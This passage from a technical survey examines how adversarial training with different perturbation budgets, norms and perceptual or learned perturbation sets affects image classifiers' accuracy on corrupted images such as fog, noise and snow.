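The way the images were selected explains some of this. The ordinary network got all 2,140 wrong to begin with, so altering them could not lower its accuracy. Trimming 2% from the edges moved 738 of them out of the group and 873 others into it. The photographs that received the transplants were also ones the network classified easily. The study is better evidence that these errors are fragile than that fine detail causes them. It did not include corrupted images, so whether fog or noise disturbs the same features remains untested.

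Attacks may not all work through the same features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses an ensemble of networks to distinguish attacks that add or remove non-robust features from attacks that fool a network in some other way. Adversarially trained networks lost their robustness once the perturbations were large enough to alter the features that predict the label.

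## How the size and norm of the training perturbation decide the outcome

Most of the adversarially trained networks compared so far come from research on attacks, where the usual perturbation budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. By about 2020, many researchers had concluded from tests of such networks that adversarial training lowers accuracy on corrupted images, or at best leaves it unchanged. Rusak and colleagues had found that it lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C, especially for fog and contrast, and on a corrupted version of MNIST. They noted that this contradicted Hendrycks and Dietterich's results with adversarial logit pairing and Ford and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10. They also found a partial exception in universal adversarial training, which looks for one perturbation that fools the network on many images. It slightly raised AlexNet's average accuracy on ImageNet-C but severely lowered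 accuracy on some corruptions.

Other studies also found that adversarially trained models handled ImageNet corruptions poorly. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) reports that conventional adversarial training cut a ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 25 points, to 51%, and left it with an mCE of 95.5, hardly better than AlexNet's 100. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020), adversarial training improved accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, but on ImageNet-C adversarially trained ResNet-50s did worse than ordinary ones, scoring 31.1% with an ℓ2 budget of 3 and 23.8% with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

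Kireev and colleagues (2022) objected that this view rested on published models whose developers had chosen the perturbation budget with attacks in mind. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* already contained a hint that the budget mattered. Its method, which fits the budget to each training image, raised clean accuracy by more than 10 points over the conventional method and also improved the corruption score.

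### Accuracy across budgets on CIFAR-10

Kireev and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 at ℓ∞ budgets from 0.1/255 upwards. At small budgets they computed each attack with a single gradient step, which roughly doubles the compute needed for ordinary training. At 8/255 and above they used ten PGD steps, because single-step training at those budgets can produce a network that resists only single-step attacks.

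Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 74.6% with ordinary training to 82.7% with adversarial training at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, then fell to 73.8% at the standard budget of 8/255. Ford and colleagues had found a gain at 8/255. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to the network and training settings, so the effect at that budget seems sensitive to such details. A small budget also helped in a larger network, where the best ℓ∞ budget raised accuracy from 75.6% to 84.8%.

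A second sweep found nearly the same peak. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) used PGD to train a ResNet-18 at every whole-number budget from 1/255 to 12/255. Average accuracy over 19 corruptions was 81.8% at 1/255, 82.0% at 2/255, 75.5% at 8/255 and 69.4% at 12/255. The network trained without adversarial training reached only 85.6% clean accuracy, so the results are better for comparing budgets than for measuring the gain over ordinary training.

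Two other papers from 2021 report the same general pattern. *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* finds that accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images first rises and then falls as the perturbation budget grows. *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition* finds that small budgets lower both the bias on CIFAR-10-C, the part of the error that remains after averaging over many training runs, and the variance, the part that differs between runs.

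Kireev and colleagues attribute the fall at larger budgets to lower clean accuracy, since a network that misclassifies more clean images will usually misclassify more corrupted ones too. At 1/255, clean accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 93.3%. The loss grows quickly at larger budgets, even with recent methods. Networks trained with *SORA* (2026), a fast form of adversarial training, had 87.9% clean accuracy at 4/255, 79.9% at 8/255 and 67.7% at 16/255.

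Sridhar and colleagues suggest another cause. In their networks trained at small perturbation budgets, the values entering the last activation function were on average farther from zero, so a corruption should be less likely to switch a unit on or off. They did not manipulate these values directly, so their evidence is only correlational.

### Changing the norm

On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 lets the adversary change one colour value by about 25 levels out of 255, or all 3,072 values by less than half a level each. Kireev and colleagues found that this budget gave the best corruption accuracy, 83.4%, of any they tried with either norm.

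The table shows the budget with the best corruption accuracy for each norm. ImageNet-100 consists of every tenth ImageNet class, at 224 by 224 pixels.

| | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) | Calibration error on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
| Ordinary training | 95.1 | 74.6 | 16.6 |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 93.3 | 82.7 | 10.8 |
| ℓ2 adversarial training | 93.6 | 83.4 | 10.5 |
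| **ImageNet-100** | | | |
| Ordinary training | 86.6 | 47.5 | 10.0 |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 86.5 | 47.7 | 12.4 |
| ℓ2 adversarial training | 86.3 | 48.4 | 9.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the size of the budget matters much more than the norm. Switching from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 adds 0.7 points when both budgets are well chosen. Raising the ℓ2 budget from 0.1 to 0.5, the usual value in research on attacks, loses 4 points, and raising it to 1 loses nearly 10.

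Calibration error measures the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. If a network is 80% confident about a group of images and gets 65% of them right, the gap for that group is 15 points, and the calibration error averages these gaps across groups. Adversarial training greatly reduced calibration error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images but raised it slightly on clean ones, from 2.9% to between 3.7% and 3.9%. The error on corrupted images tended to keep falling as the perturbation budget grew, even after accuracy had begun to drop. Kireev and colleagues point out that this is expected, since a classifier that gives every class the same probability is perfectly calibrated.

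The calibration benefit is doubtful on ImageNet-100. ℓ∞ training made calibration worse, and the small improvement from ℓ2 training disappeared after temperature rescaling, a standard correction that divides a network's scores by one constant fitted on clean images. After rescaling, the calibration error was 6.4% for ordinary training, 6.5% for ℓ2 training and 10.9% for ℓ∞ training. On CIFAR-10, ℓ2 training still helped after rescaling, with a calibration error of 5.8% compared with 11.3% for ordinary training.

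### Much smaller gains on ImageNet

The largest accuracy gain on ImageNet-100 is 0.9 points, about a tenth of the gain on CIFAR-10, and it comes only from the stronger corruptions. At the highest severity, ℓ2 training raised accuracy from 25.4% to 27.9%, but at the lowest it reduced accuracy from 70.9% to 70.1%.

Kireev and colleagues did not have the resources to run such a sweep on the full ImageNet. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested a published set of ResNet-50s that covers both norms. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) uses models from the same collection and reports that they were trained with three PGD steps, each two thirds of the perturbation budget. The table shows part of the sweep. Its last column gives results on ten further corruptions that their designers chose to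 look different from those in ImageNet-C.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean images | ImageNet-C, 19 corruptions | Ten other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.8 | 40.9 | 39.7 |
| ℓ2, 0.03 | 75.8 | 42.1 | 39.8 |
| ℓ2, 0.25 | 74.1 | 42.0 | 39.6 |
| ℓ2, 1 | 70.4 | 38.8 | 37.9 |
| ℓ2, 5 | 56.1 | 30.7 | 31.2 |
| ℓ∞, 0.5/255 | 73.7 | 40.1 | 40.0 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 54.5 | 28.8 | 31.9 |

Adversarial training with small ℓ2 budgets gains about 1 point on ImageNet-C and essentially nothing on the ten other corruptions. Another ordinary ResNet-50 in the study scored 41.1% on ImageNet-C, so the 1-point gain is not much larger than the variation between ordinary networks.

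None of the ℓ∞ budgets improved accuracy on ImageNet-C, but the smallest one tested, 0.5/255, may already be too large. Changing every value in a 224-by-224 image by that amount gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.76, three times the largest ℓ2 budget that helped. *Explicit Tradeoffs* cautions that the two norms are hard to compare because training with each one protects against different attacks.

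The ratio of corruption accuracy to clean accuracy suggests why the budget has such different effects on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, this ratio stays between 53% and 57% at every budget and in both norms in Gavrikov and Keuper's sweep. Large budgets therefore reduce accuracy on corrupted and clean images by roughly the same proportion, at least on average. On CIFAR-10, ℓ2 training with a budget of 0.1 raises the ratio from 78% to 89%, so the network loses a much smaller share of its clean accuracy when images are corrupted.

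Part of the accuracy lost at large budgets on ImageNet can be recovered. Batch normalization layers rescale a network's features using averages recorded during training, and corrupted images have different averages. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* recalculated the averages on corrupted images, which raised the adversarially trained networks' accuracy from 31.1% to 46.9% and from 23.8% to 38.1%. This method requires corrupted images at test time. It also helps ordinary networks, so the results do not show that adversarially trained networks would outperform them.

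Some researchers still test only one large budget. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) fine-tunes a ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, nearly 8/255, and evaluates it on ImageNet-C. In Gavrikov and Keuper's sweep, the 8/255 network had the lowest corruption accuracy of the adversarially trained networks.

### How Gaussian augmentation overfits to one noise strength

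Kireev and colleagues also asked why adversarial training beat Gaussian augmentation on CIFAR-10-C, by 83.4% to 80.5%, when they added noise to every training image. They point out that noise with $\sigma = 0.05$ is nearly always about 2.77 long on CIFAR-10, so training on it approximately minimizes

$$E_{\lVert\rho\rVert_2=\sigma\sqrt{n}}\,\left[L(\theta,\,x+\rho,\,y)\right],$$

the average loss on a sphere around each image, where $n$ is the number of pixel values. Nothing in this objective controls the loss inside the sphere, even at the clean image in its centre. Adversarial training minimizes the largest loss anywhere in a ball, which includes the centre.

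Average loss was measured on 1,000 test images as the noise level rose from 0 to 0.1. The network trained with noise of 0.05 on every image had its lowest loss just below 0.05 and a higher loss on either side, because training had fitted it to noise of that strength. The adversarially trained network did not show this pattern.

Adding noise to only half of each batch largely fixes the problem on CIFAR-10. With the noise level retuned to 0.1, clean accuracy rose from 92.5% to 93.2% and corruption accuracy from 80.5% to 85.0%. Most of the improvement was on corruptions other than noise. Accuracy rose from 72.0% to 82.2% on motion blur, from 76.0% to 85.2% on zoom blur and from 58.4% to 66.3% on contrast, but by only 2 points on shot noise. Ford and colleagues' version, which draws a different noise level for each image, falls between the two schemes.

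Overfitting to noise strength was worse on ImageNet-100. Adding noise to every image did not help at any strength tried, and the best result, 46.7%, came from the weakest noise in the search. With noise on half the images, corruption accuracy was 55.2%, though clean accuracy fell to 83.8%. Some overfitting remained, since the loss at a noise level of 0.2 was 1.6 times the loss at 0.45.

A network can also specialize in one type of noise. In *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions*, networks trained on CIFAR-100 with a mixture of random perturbations improved much more than those trained with a single type, and lost a similar amount of clean accuracy. On TinyImageNet, no single type significantly lowered the mCE.

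The corrected baseline, which adds Gaussian noise to half of each training batch, beats ℓ2 adversarial training on average, but the comparison is unfair because the test includes Gaussian noise. A fairer comparison leaves out all three noise corruptions. By Kireev and colleagues' figures, average accuracy on the other 12 is 80.1% for ordinary training, 83.8% for ℓ2 adversarial training and 83.9% for half-batch noise. On CIFAR-10, well-tuned random noise therefore does as well as adversarial training on blur, weather and digital corruptions.

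Adversarial training does more than smooth the loss very close to each image. For small enough perturbations, adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation are both equivalent to penalizing the gradient of the loss. But when Kireev and colleagues trained a network with such a penalty, it reached only 78.3%.

### How a radius of 0.1 can help against much larger corruptions

The ℓ2 norms that Kireev and colleagues list for the 15 corruptions at five severities average about 5.1. That is about fifty times the best ℓ2 budget, well above the order of magnitude they describe. The norms range from 0.43 for the mildest defocus blur to 12.95 for the strongest brightness change.

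The flat-boundary calculation explains how such a small budget can matter for noise. If training increases an image's distance from the boundary from 0.1 to 0.2, the error rate in Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ drops from 16% to 2.3%, even though that noise has an $L_2$ norm of about 5.5. Kireev and colleagues think something similar may happen with the other corruptions, but acknowledge that these are more varied than the noise in Ford and colleagues' argument.

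The length of a structured corruption is a poor guide to how much it lowers accuracy. Fog and brightness changes have similar lengths, yet the adversarially trained network classified 77.5% of foggy images correctly and 92.0% of brightened ones. For elastic distortion, the average length falls from 7.4 at the lowest severity to 4.8 at the highest. This is partly why Kireev and colleagues developed RLAT, a form of adversarial training based on a perceptual distance.

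### Fog and contrast get worse at every budget

The average hides the fact that each corruption has its own best budget. These are Kireev and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for ℓ2 training:

| Accuracy (%), by ℓ2 budget | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Impulse noise | 51.5 | 58.7 | 66.4 | 75.1 | 79.7 | 75.0 |
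| Glass blur | 56.6 | 62.7 | 72.9 | 77.2 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| JPEG compression | 79.3 | 86.0 | 89.9 | 90.2 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
| Frost | 80.6 | 84.4 | 87.5 | 86.9 | 79.7 | 71.5 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 65.9 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 81.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

Accuracy on impulse noise is highest at a perturbation budget of 0.5, ten times the best budget for frost. Accuracy on fog and contrast falls from the smallest budget onwards, so no budget in this sweep avoids the tradeoff, but a small one makes the loss much smaller. Accuracy on fog drops by 11 points at a budget of 0.1 and by 27 points at 0.5.

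Kireev and colleagues write that ℓ2 training improves accuracy in each of the four corruption groups. Their individual results, averaged by the benchmark's groups, mostly support this. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, accuracy rises from 53% to 82% on noise, from 75% to 83% on blur and from 79% to 83% on digital corruptions. Accuracy on weather falls from 86.3% to 85.8%, because the loss on fog slightly outweighs the gains on snow and frost. At a budget of 0.05, accuracy improves in all four groups, though only barely on weather.

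Adversarial training with a budget of 0.1 raises accuracy by an average of 12 points across the 13 corruptions other than fog and contrast, but lowers it by 12 points on those two. It therefore improves overall accuracy on corrupted images unless at least half of them have fog or low contrast. Fog and contrast are 2 of the benchmark's 15 corruptions, but they could well affect more than half the images from a roadside camera in a foggy valley.

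*Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* suggests that performance drops on fog, brightness and contrast because these corruptions shrink pixel values, which makes a fixed budget relatively larger, and that a smaller budget should work better for them. The advice fits Kireev and colleagues' results, but the explanation is less convincing because the benchmark's brightness corruption makes images lighter. Kireev and colleagues also found no budget that improved performance on fog or contrast.

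AdvProp, a variant of adversarial training, nearly avoids the loss on fog. It trains on clean and attacked images together, with separate batch normalization layers for each, and uses only the layers for clean images at test time. In Kireev and colleagues' tests, it scored 88.2% on fog, against 88.5% for the ordinary network, and its average of 82.9% was close to that of plain ℓ∞ training. It still lost 8 points on contrast, and it scored 77.0% on Gaussian noise, against 83.4% for the ℓ2 network. Mixing clean and attacked images without the separate layers did not improve the average.

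### Whether the budgets were tuned to the test

Kireev and colleagues chose each method's perturbation budget by accuracy on the test corruptions, which is common in this field but can inflate scores. As a check, they repeated the selection using the benchmark's four extra corruptions. They got the same budget in every case except ℓ∞ training on ImageNet-100, where the new budget gave the same test accuracy of 47.7%.

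The 9-point gain on CIFAR-10 is too large to plausibly come from picking the best of a handful of budgets. The 0.9-point gain on ImageNet-100 is less secure, since it is the best of four ℓ2 budgets and Kireev and colleagues report no repeated runs there. Their check uses extra corruptions, such as speckle noise and Gaussian blur, from the same families as the test corruptions. As they acknowledge, it therefore cannot show that the chosen budget suits a different mixture. On a test set made up of fog and low contrast, the best choice would be no adversarial training.

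A more basic objection to choosing the budget for corruptions is that it sacrifices most of the protection against adversarial attacks that Mądry and colleagues designed adversarial training to provide. In Sridhar and colleagues' sweep, the networks trained at 1/255 and 2/255 did best on corruptions, but their accuracy under a PGD attack at 8/255 was only 7.7% and 19.4%, compared with 48.8% for the network trained at 8/255.

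## Adversarial training with perceptual, parametric and learned perturbation sets

Kireev and colleagues found no pixel budget that improved accuracy on fog or contrast. One response is to change the kinds of alteration allowed in training. A person hardly notices when a photograph is rotated by a few degrees or brightened evenly, but almost every pixel value changes, so the result lies far outside a small ℓ2 or ℓ∞ ball. Researchers have therefore tried perturbation sets based on perceived similarity, on known formulas such as rotation, and on generative models that learn from examples how snow or blur changes an image.

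Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, write the general form of this training as

$$\min_\theta\; E_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,\, G(x,\delta),\, y)\right].$$

The function $G$ alters the image $x$ according to a setting $\delta$, which the adversary chooses from a set $\Delta$. If $G(x,\delta)=x+\delta$ and $\Delta$ is an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 ball, this is ordinary adversarial training. If $G$ rotates the image, $\delta$ is the angle of rotation.

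### LPIPS, a distance based on a network's activations

LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, measures how differently a neural network responds to two images. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, calculate it from the outputs of several layers. At each position in a layer, they scale the vector of channel values to length 1, which gives $\hat g_l(x)$ for layer $l$. They then divide by the square root of the layer's width times its height, so that large layers don't dominate, and join everything into one long vector:

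$$\phi(x)=\left(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1h_1}},\dots,\frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_Lh_L}}\right),\qquad d(x_1,x_2)=\lVert\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\rVert_2 .$$

The original LPIPS weights the layers to fit human judgements, but Laidlaw and colleagues left the weights out. To check the distance against human vision, they showed people an original image and an attacked one for a second each and asked whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, LPIPS computed with AlexNet correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who saw a difference.

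LPIPS also ranks some common corruptions more sensibly than the ℓ2 norm. Kireev and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10-C, the strongest brightness change has a larger ℓ2 norm than the strongest Gaussian noise (12.95 versus 5.34), although the noise does far more harm. LPIPS reverses the order, with distances of 0.132 for brightness and 0.359 for noise. But the thickest fog (0.332) and the strongest loss of contrast (0.386) have LPIPS distances close to that of the strongest noise. The argument that pixel norms exaggerate the change therefore holds for brightness and for mild fog, which has an LPIPS distance of 0.022, but not for thick fog, which is a large change by either measure.

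### Perceptual adversarial training

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) lets the adversary choose any image within an LPIPS distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. This attack is harder to run than PGD within an ℓ∞ ball because the step and the projection both depend on a neural network, instead of being simple operations on pixel values.

Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of $\phi$ with respect to the pixel values. A small change $\delta$ moves $\phi(x)$ by about $J\delta$, so the best step of perceptual size $\eta$ maximizes $\nabla L^\top\delta$ subject to $\lVert J\delta\rVert_2\le\eta$. Its direction is $(J^\top J)^{-1}\nabla L$. Even for a CIFAR-10 image, $J^\top J$ has 3,072 rows and columns, and it changes with each image and step, so Laidlaw and colleagues could only approximate this direction.

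Projecting onto the LPIPS ball is no easier, because the ball isn't convex and no formula gives its closest point to an image outside it. One of their methods does a binary search along the straight line back to the original image, and each trial needs another pass through the network.

For training, they replaced the hard limit with a penalty:

$$\max_{\tilde x}\; L(\theta,\tilde x,y)-\lambda\,\max\left(0,\; d(\tilde x,x)-\varepsilon\right).$$

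The fast version takes ten steps, raises $\lambda$ on a fixed schedule and skips the projection, so some training images end up outside the ball.

Laidlaw and colleagues designed PAT to resist attacks that a model has not trained on, and it does this fairly well. On ImageNet-100, they attacked each test image in five ways that PAT had not trained on, including small pixel changes, spatial warping and recolouring. The best PAT network classified 32.5% of images correctly under all five, compared with 12.3% for ℓ2 adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 89.1% for ordinary training.

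The evidence on common corruptions is weaker. Laidlaw and colleagues report only relative mCE, which makes a network that has lost clean accuracy look better than it is. By that score, where lower is better, the same network beat ordinary training on ImageNet-100-C (0.37 against 0.55) but was worse on the weather corruptions (0.60 against 0.56). When Kireev and colleagues measured plain accuracy, a published PAT network scored 45.2% on corrupted images and a smaller, ordinarily trained network scored 47.5%. The PAT network was more accurate only under severe corruption, with 29.1% against 25.4% at the highest severity.

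### RLAT: moving the perturbation inside the network

Kireev and colleagues made perceptual training cheaper with relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), which avoids the projection problem by perturbing the network's internal activations directly. Suppose that LPIPS uses a single layer of the classifier being trained. Let $\phi$ be the part of the classifier up to that layer and $h$ the rest, so the output for image $x$ is $h(\phi(x))$. The adversary's problem is

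$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(h(\phi(x+\delta)),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\rVert_2\le\varepsilon .$$

Now introduce a slack variable $\tilde\delta$ for the change in the layer's output. The same problem becomes

$$\max_{\delta,\tilde\delta}\; L\big(h(\phi(x)+\tilde\delta),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\tilde\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon,\quad \tilde\delta=\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x).$$

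The last constraint says that some change to the pixels must actually produce $\tilde\delta$. Kireev and colleagues drop it, which leaves

$$\max_{\lVert\tilde\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}\; L\big(h(\phi(x)+\tilde\delta),y\big).$$

This is an ordinary ℓ2 problem in the space of activations, where projection only means shortening a vector that is too long. Dropping a constraint can't lower the maximum, so a classifier that is robust to every permitted $\tilde\delta$ is also robust to every image in the original set. However, some training may be wasted on activations that no image could produce.

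With several layers, each layer gets its own perturbation and its own budget:

$$\max_{\tilde\delta^{(1)},\dots,\tilde\delta^{(L)}} L\big(g_L(\dots g_1(x+\tilde\delta^{(1)})\dots+\tilde\delta^{(L)}),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\tilde\delta^{(l)}\rVert_2\le\varepsilon_l .$$

Here $g_1,\dots,g_L$ are the successive stages of the network. RLAT perturbs the input, the output of the first convolution and the outputs of the four groups of layers after it. The attack takes a single step, starting with all the perturbations at zero, computing the gradient for each one and scaling it to length $\varepsilon_l$. Kireev and colleagues set $\varepsilon_l$ in proportion to the size of the layer and in inverse proportion to its depth, because this rule worked better than the alternatives they tried. The rule doesn't follow from LPIPS, so the final method no longer corresponds to a fixed LPIPS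 budget. RLAT still protects against LPIPS attacks, and does so better than ℓ2 training or PAT when all three use the settings that are best for corruptions.

| | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
| Ordinary training | 95.1 | 74.6 | 0.8 |
| ℓ2 adversarial training | 93.6 | 83.4 | 1.3 |
| PAT | 93.4 | 80.6 | 9.4 |
| RLAT | 93.1 | 84.1 | 1.8 |
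| **ImageNet-100** | | | |
| Ordinary training | 86.6 | 47.5 | 3.9 |
| ℓ2 adversarial training | 86.3 | 48.4 | 5.8 |
| PAT | 71.5 | 45.2 | 120 |
| RLAT | 86.5 | 48.8 | 6.2 |

The 120 hours for PAT are for a larger network on different hardware, so only the CIFAR-10 times are directly comparable. Kireev and colleagues also report a second corruption accuracy for PAT on CIFAR-10, 82.4%, which is still below that of ℓ2 training.

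RLAT's advantage over plain ℓ2 training is small. Three repeated runs on CIFAR-10 averaged 84.0% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so the 0.7-point lead there is probably real, but the 0.4-point lead on ImageNet-100 could be chance. The CIFAR-10 lead comes entirely from the three noises and glass blur, where RLAT gains between 2 and 5 points on each. RLAT's perceptual set does not solve the problem that pixel norms have with fog and contrast, where RLAT scores 76.7% and 62.6%. Both scores are about a point lower than those of ℓ2 training, which was already far behind ordinary training.

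RLAT also adds to the benefit of data augmentation. Adding it to AugMix raised corruption accuracy from 86.6% to 88.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 52.3% to 54.8% on ImageNet-100. AugMix with ℓ2 adversarial training reached 88.3% on CIFAR-10, so most of the gain there doesn't depend on LPIPS. The full version of AugMix also penalizes a network for predicting differently on altered copies of the same image. Its corruption accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 88.6% to 89.6% with RLAT and to 89.0% with ℓ2 adversarial training. On ImageNet-100, RLAT raised the full version's corruption accuracy from 59.3% to 61.1% but lowered its clean accuracy from 88.4% to 87.1%.

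### Parametric sets

When a formula describes the expected change, the adversary can search over the formula's parameters. For rotation, Robey and colleagues use $G(x,\delta)=R(\delta)x$, where $R(\delta)$ rotates the image by an angle $\delta$. For the background colour of handwritten digits, $\delta$ contains the red, green and blue values of a colour, and $G$ paints that colour over every dark pixel. These changes can be very large in pixel norm, even though the adversary controls only one number for rotation and three for colour.

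The parameter range must exclude transformations that change the label. Rotating a 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9, so adversarial training over all angles would train a digit classifier on wrong labels. ℓ∞ training with a small budget rarely has this problem.

Weather is harder to express as a formula. The fog in ImageNet-C comes from a program with a strength setting. An adversary could search over that setting, but the model would then be trained on the test corruption. Robey and colleagues argue that nobody has a usable formula for real snow, so $G$ has to be learned from images.

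### Sets learned from pairs of images

*Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) trains a conditional variational autoencoder on pairs of images, each a clean image and a corrupted version of it. The encoder summarizes the difference between the two images in a short list of numbers, the latent code $z$. The decoder $g$ is trained to reconstruct the corrupted image from the clean image and the code. Training also penalizes codes that differ too much from those that another network predicts from the clean image alone, which keeps the codes for real corruptions close together.

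The perturbation set is everything the decoder can produce from codes in a ball:

$$S(x)=\{\,g(z,x):\lVert z\rVert_2\le\varepsilon\,\}.$$

The adversary runs PGD on $z$, backpropagating through the classifier and the decoder. Projection is simple because the ball is in the space of codes, even if the resulting set of images is complicated.

A learned set could miss the real corruptions or consist mostly of unrealistic images. Wong and Kolter therefore prove that if the autoencoder trains well enough, the set contains a close approximation of each corrupted image, and random codes produce such approximations with reasonable probability. They note that autoencoders may not reach the theorem's ideal limits in practice.

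In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the autoencoder learned from 12 common corruptions, none of them noise, at the highest severity. They then tested classifiers on those 12 corruptions and on three others: Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. The last column of the table shows accuracy against an adversary that searches a ball that contains three quarters of the codes for real corruptions.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | 12 known corruptions | 3 new corruptions | Worst case in the learned set |
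|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 10.1 |
| ℓ2 adversarial training | 90.8 | 74.4 | 82.8 | 20.6 |
| Training on the corrupted images | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 17.8 |
| Random codes from the learned set | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 43.4 |
| Adversarial codes from the learned set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 55.6 |

Training with the learned set improved accuracy on corrupted images and kept nearly all of the clean accuracy. Random codes did equally well on both groups of corruptions, so the adversary contributed little to this result. Searching for the worst code helped only in the worst-case test, where it added 12 points. On one graphics card, training the autoencoder took 22 hours and adversarially training the classifier took 28 more.

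A second experiment used photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 real lighting conditions, and trained models to label the material at each point in the image. This time, training directly on the photographs gave higher average accuracy under varied lighting (45.2%) than training with the learned set, which gave 41.5% with random codes and 41.7% with adversarial ones. The adversarial version was again much better in the worst case, with 35.4% against 27.1% for training on the photographs.

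### Sets learned without pairs

Photographs of the same street sign in sunshine and in snow are hard to collect. Robey and colleagues need only two unpaired, unlabelled sets of images, one with a condition such as snow and one without it. They use an image style translation method that separates the content of a scene from nuisance factors such as weather. Varying the nuisance code $\delta$ then changes how heavy the snow is in the same scene.

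Robey and colleagues propose three ways to use the generator when training a classifier. Model-based data augmentation draws $\delta$ at random. Model-based robust training draws $k$ random values and keeps the one with the highest loss, and model-based adversarial training searches for a high-loss value by gradient ascent. In all three, the classifier also trains on the clean images. They report gains of up to 30 percentage points over earlier methods on parts of ImageNet-C, including snow, contrast, brightness and frost.

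Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, compared these methods on small images of traffic signs in 14 classes. They trained each network five times, with the generator simulating either mild (severity 2 of 5) or the most severe weather. The worst-of-$k$ method tried ten random values, and the gradient search took ten steps.

When trained on severe snow, the three methods were almost equally accurate in the heaviest snow. Random draws reached 76.1%, the worst of ten 76.2% and gradient search 75.8%. Ordinary training and ℓ∞ adversarial training at 8/255 were both below 70%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between random draws and gradient search runs from −1.3 to 1.9 points, so neither can have a large advantage over the other.

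Rain gave a different result:

| Accuracy in the heaviest rain (%) | Trained on mild rain | Trained on severe rain |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 66.1 | 59.2 |
| Gradient search | 70.2 | 62.8 |

Ordinary training reached 57.9%, ℓ∞ adversarial training 54.0% and AugMix only 29.7%. Training on severe rain with random draws was therefore barely better than not training on rain. Training on mild rain worked much better, even when the test was in heavy rain. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues don't establish why. The generator may produce mild rain more realistically than severe rain, or severe rain may hide too much of the sign for the network to learn from it.

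After training on mild rain, gradient search gave accuracy 4.1 points higher than random draws did (confidence interval 1.0 to 7.2). Martínez-Martínez and colleagues still recommend random draws as an efficient compromise, which they say loses no significant performance. Their claim holds for snow, and for calibration in both snow and rain, but not for accuracy in rain.

All three model-based methods improved calibration. At the highest severity, their calibration error was about 20% in snow and 20 to 22% in rain, compared with more than 30% for ordinary training. Random draws call the generator once per batch of images, while the other two methods repeat their work ten times. Gradient search was the slowest in practice, and starting it from a random draw or from the worst of ten draws brought no consistent benefit. The study covers only one dataset, two kinds of weather and a four-layer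 network, so these rankings might change with larger models.

### Whether the protection extends to unnamed corruptions

Training against one narrow kind of change gives little protection against others, at least under attack. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against spatial warping. It correctly classified 53.9% of adversarially warped images, but only 5.1% of recoloured images and 0.2% of images altered by an ℓ2 attack. A network trained against recolouring scored 65.0% on recoloured images and 0.0% on warped ones. These worst-case tests are more demanding than average corruptions, but fine-tuning on blur or noise alone, without an adversary, has transferred similarly poorly.

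A broad set does better. Wong and Kolter's network scored 89.9% on three corruptions left out of its training, almost the same as on the 12 it was trained on. However, one of the three, Gaussian blur, closely resembles the defocus blur used in training, and they did not test the network on noise. Their ℓ2-trained network, which used no corruptions in training, scored 82.8% on the same three, so ℓ2 training alone gave about two thirds of the gain over ordinary training.

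Robey and colleagues report another kind of transfer, in which a generator trained on one dataset improves robustness on a different one. This is useful when examples of snow exist for some objects but not others, although the developer still has to know that snow is the problem.

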